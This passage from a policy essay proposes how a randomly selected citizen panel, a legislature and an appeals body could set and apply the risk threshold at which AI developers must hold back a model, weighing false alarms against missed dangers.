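| 1 to 19 | 5% | Release | Either | Hold back |
| 1 to 99 | 1% | Hold back | Hold back | Hold back |

Within this range, more testing could change the decision only for someone in the middle row.

The teams would also explain what their weights mean in lives. Someone who counts all deaths equally would consider the missed danger, with 10,000 deaths, about 33 times as bad as the false alarm, with 300. A team might choose a higher ratio if it believes that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, or a lower ratio if it also counts the other benefits that people would lose during the delay.

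Next, 60 people drawn by lot would spend several weekends questioning the teams. The 24 members of a Dutch panel on health insurance did similar work, going through eight cases over three weekends (Jansen, Baltussen and colleagues, 2020, *The Dutch Citizen Forum on Public Reimbursement of Healthcare*).

Drawing people by lot would leave out some of those most at risk. A group that makes up 1% of the population has about a 55% chance of having no members on a panel of 60. Spokespeople for vulnerable hospitals, patients waiting for new treatments, other countries and future generations would therefore give evidence and question the analysts. They would not vote because, as *Patient and public involvement* explains, groups with a stake in the result may be biased by it, while members of the public can act as impartial judges, somewhat like a jury. But the panel would have to answer the spokespeople's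 objections in writing.

Suppose the panel recommends weights between 1 to 24 and 1 to 49, which give thresholds between 4% and 2%. The legislature then chooses 1 to 39, or 2.5%, and publishes its reasons. It must also say whether the threshold applies to the assessors' central estimate or to the top of their range. If the top of the range is usually twice the central estimate, applying the threshold to the top would stop models at a central estimate of 1.25%, which is equivalent to weights of 1 to 79, well outside what the panel recommended. The panel and the legislature should therefore settle the weights and the choice of estimate together.

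When a developer later has a real model ready, outside assessors estimate its danger. If their estimate is 5%, the developer must hold the model back. If new safeguards reduce the estimate to 2%, the developer may release the model or choose to wait.

A separate body would hear appeals. A developer might argue that the assessors had misread a test, or a hospital association might argue that the assessors had overlooked a type of attack. The body could order a new estimate, but it could not change the weights to suit a particular model.

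The same body would look for both kinds of error afterwards. A missed danger may cause a visible disaster, but a false alarm is harder to detect because nobody sees what would have happened if the developer had released the model. Reviewers would have to keep testing models that were held back and compare them with similar ones released elsewhere. A lack of disasters is also weak evidence that the released models were safe. If developers released 20 models that each had an independent 2% chance of being dangerous, there would be a 67% chance that none was. Even if the true figure were 5%, the chance would be 36%. Reviewers would learn more by checking the assessors' smaller predictions, as the Dutch group did with reactor parts.

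### Who could accept it

| Position | Parts it could accept | Parts it would resist |
|---|---|---|
| Developers should decide | Applying the rule; stopping a model on their own authority | Weights set by others; disclosure to assessors |
| Experts and regulators should decide | Independent estimates; consistent thresholds | A lay panel limiting their choice of weights |
| The public should decide | The panel and the legislature's vote | Special access for spokespeople, if it gave some citizens more influence |
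| The people exposed must consent | Spokespeople, written answers and appeals | The lack of a veto |

Technocrats lose less than it may seem, because experts would still estimate the danger and could expose inconsistent weights. Defenders of consent lose the most, because other people can still expose the hospital patient to a risk of death without her agreement, even though she gets someone to speak for her and a way to challenge mistakes. A strict defender of consent would call that unjust.

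*Moral and Social Values in Evidence-Informed Deliberative Processes* points out that widely held values can lack moral justification, so the procedure would also need something like Schroeder's filter. For example, the law could bar weights that count some people's deaths less because of their race or sex, even if the panel recommends them.

### Speed, secrecy and capture

Most of the slow work would happen before any model was ready. The US National Academies' chapter *Implementing the New Approach* suggests something similar for routine decisions, where agencies could use broad deliberation to design a general procedure, then add appeals and regular public reviews. It also suggests that consulting people early could save time later, because parties often go to court when an agency ignores their concerns. Some parties would still ask for more analysis just to cause delay, so each stage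 would need a deadline. Developers and regulators could stop a dangerous model without waiting for the panel.

Secrecy is less of a problem when setting the relative costs than when estimating the danger. Panel members need to know what happens to patients when a hospital loses its computers, but not how to attack those computers. The assessors and the appeals body need confidential evidence. Outsiders would have to trust their reading of it, as they now have to trust METR when Anthropic redacts its findings. But at least the developer would no longer decide what the appeals body could see.

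Companies might try to influence the panel through the choice of experts. *A survey of methods for evaluating mini-publics* describes research that found that expert opinion was one reason participants changed their minds, and recommends presenting a balance of opinions. The wording of the question can matter just as much. Shrader-Frechette reports that in a 1992 evaluation of Yucca Mountain, the Energy Department let scientists find the site only suitable or unsuitable, and treated a failure to prove it unsuitable as enough to call it suitable. Advocates on both sides should therefore approve the panel's questions and have public money to hire their own experts.

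### When politicians or rivals ignore the result

A procedure can treat participants fairly and still have little effect on policy. In 2019 and 2020, 150 French citizens chosen by lot drew up 149 proposals on climate change. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but the government dropped or weakened many. The US committee described two American exercises, one on ranking environmental risks in California and one on chemicals in drinking water, whose conclusions were later overturned in the wider political system.

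Elected politicians should be able to reject a panel's advice, but doing nothing should not be the easiest way to reject it. The panel could name one ratio within its range that would take effect after six months unless the legislature voted for another. Legislators would keep the final say, and voters would know whom to hold responsible.

A national procedure cannot bind developers in countries that don't adopt it. Once a foreign rival has released an equally capable model, holding back a domestic one may prevent much less harm. The legislature should decide in advance how far such a release changes the rules. Otherwise, every developer could cite the least careful company in the world as a reason to release its own model.

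### What could start now

A government would not need a new law to convene a panel on how to weigh false alarms against missed dangers. NICE's 2023 exercise took only four weeks of workshops. A panel on AI could use hypothetical models and publish a range of weights before anyone agreed to be bound by it. Developers could use that range when deciding whether to release a model, and explain any departure from it.

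Companies could also publish the weights they currently give to false alarms and missed dangers. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their safety commitments without clearly explaining why, and that seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors. A public record of changes, with reasons, would take little effort to keep. Evaluators could record their predictions and publish how often those predictions were right. The EU's AI Office, which already receives the frameworks of companies that signed the Code of Practice, could ask each company what ratio between the two weights its risk tiers imply.

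A binding ratio would need legislation and better estimates of danger. Until those estimates are reliable enough to base release decisions on, regulators could use the panel's range to judge whether developers have set their capability thresholds low enough.
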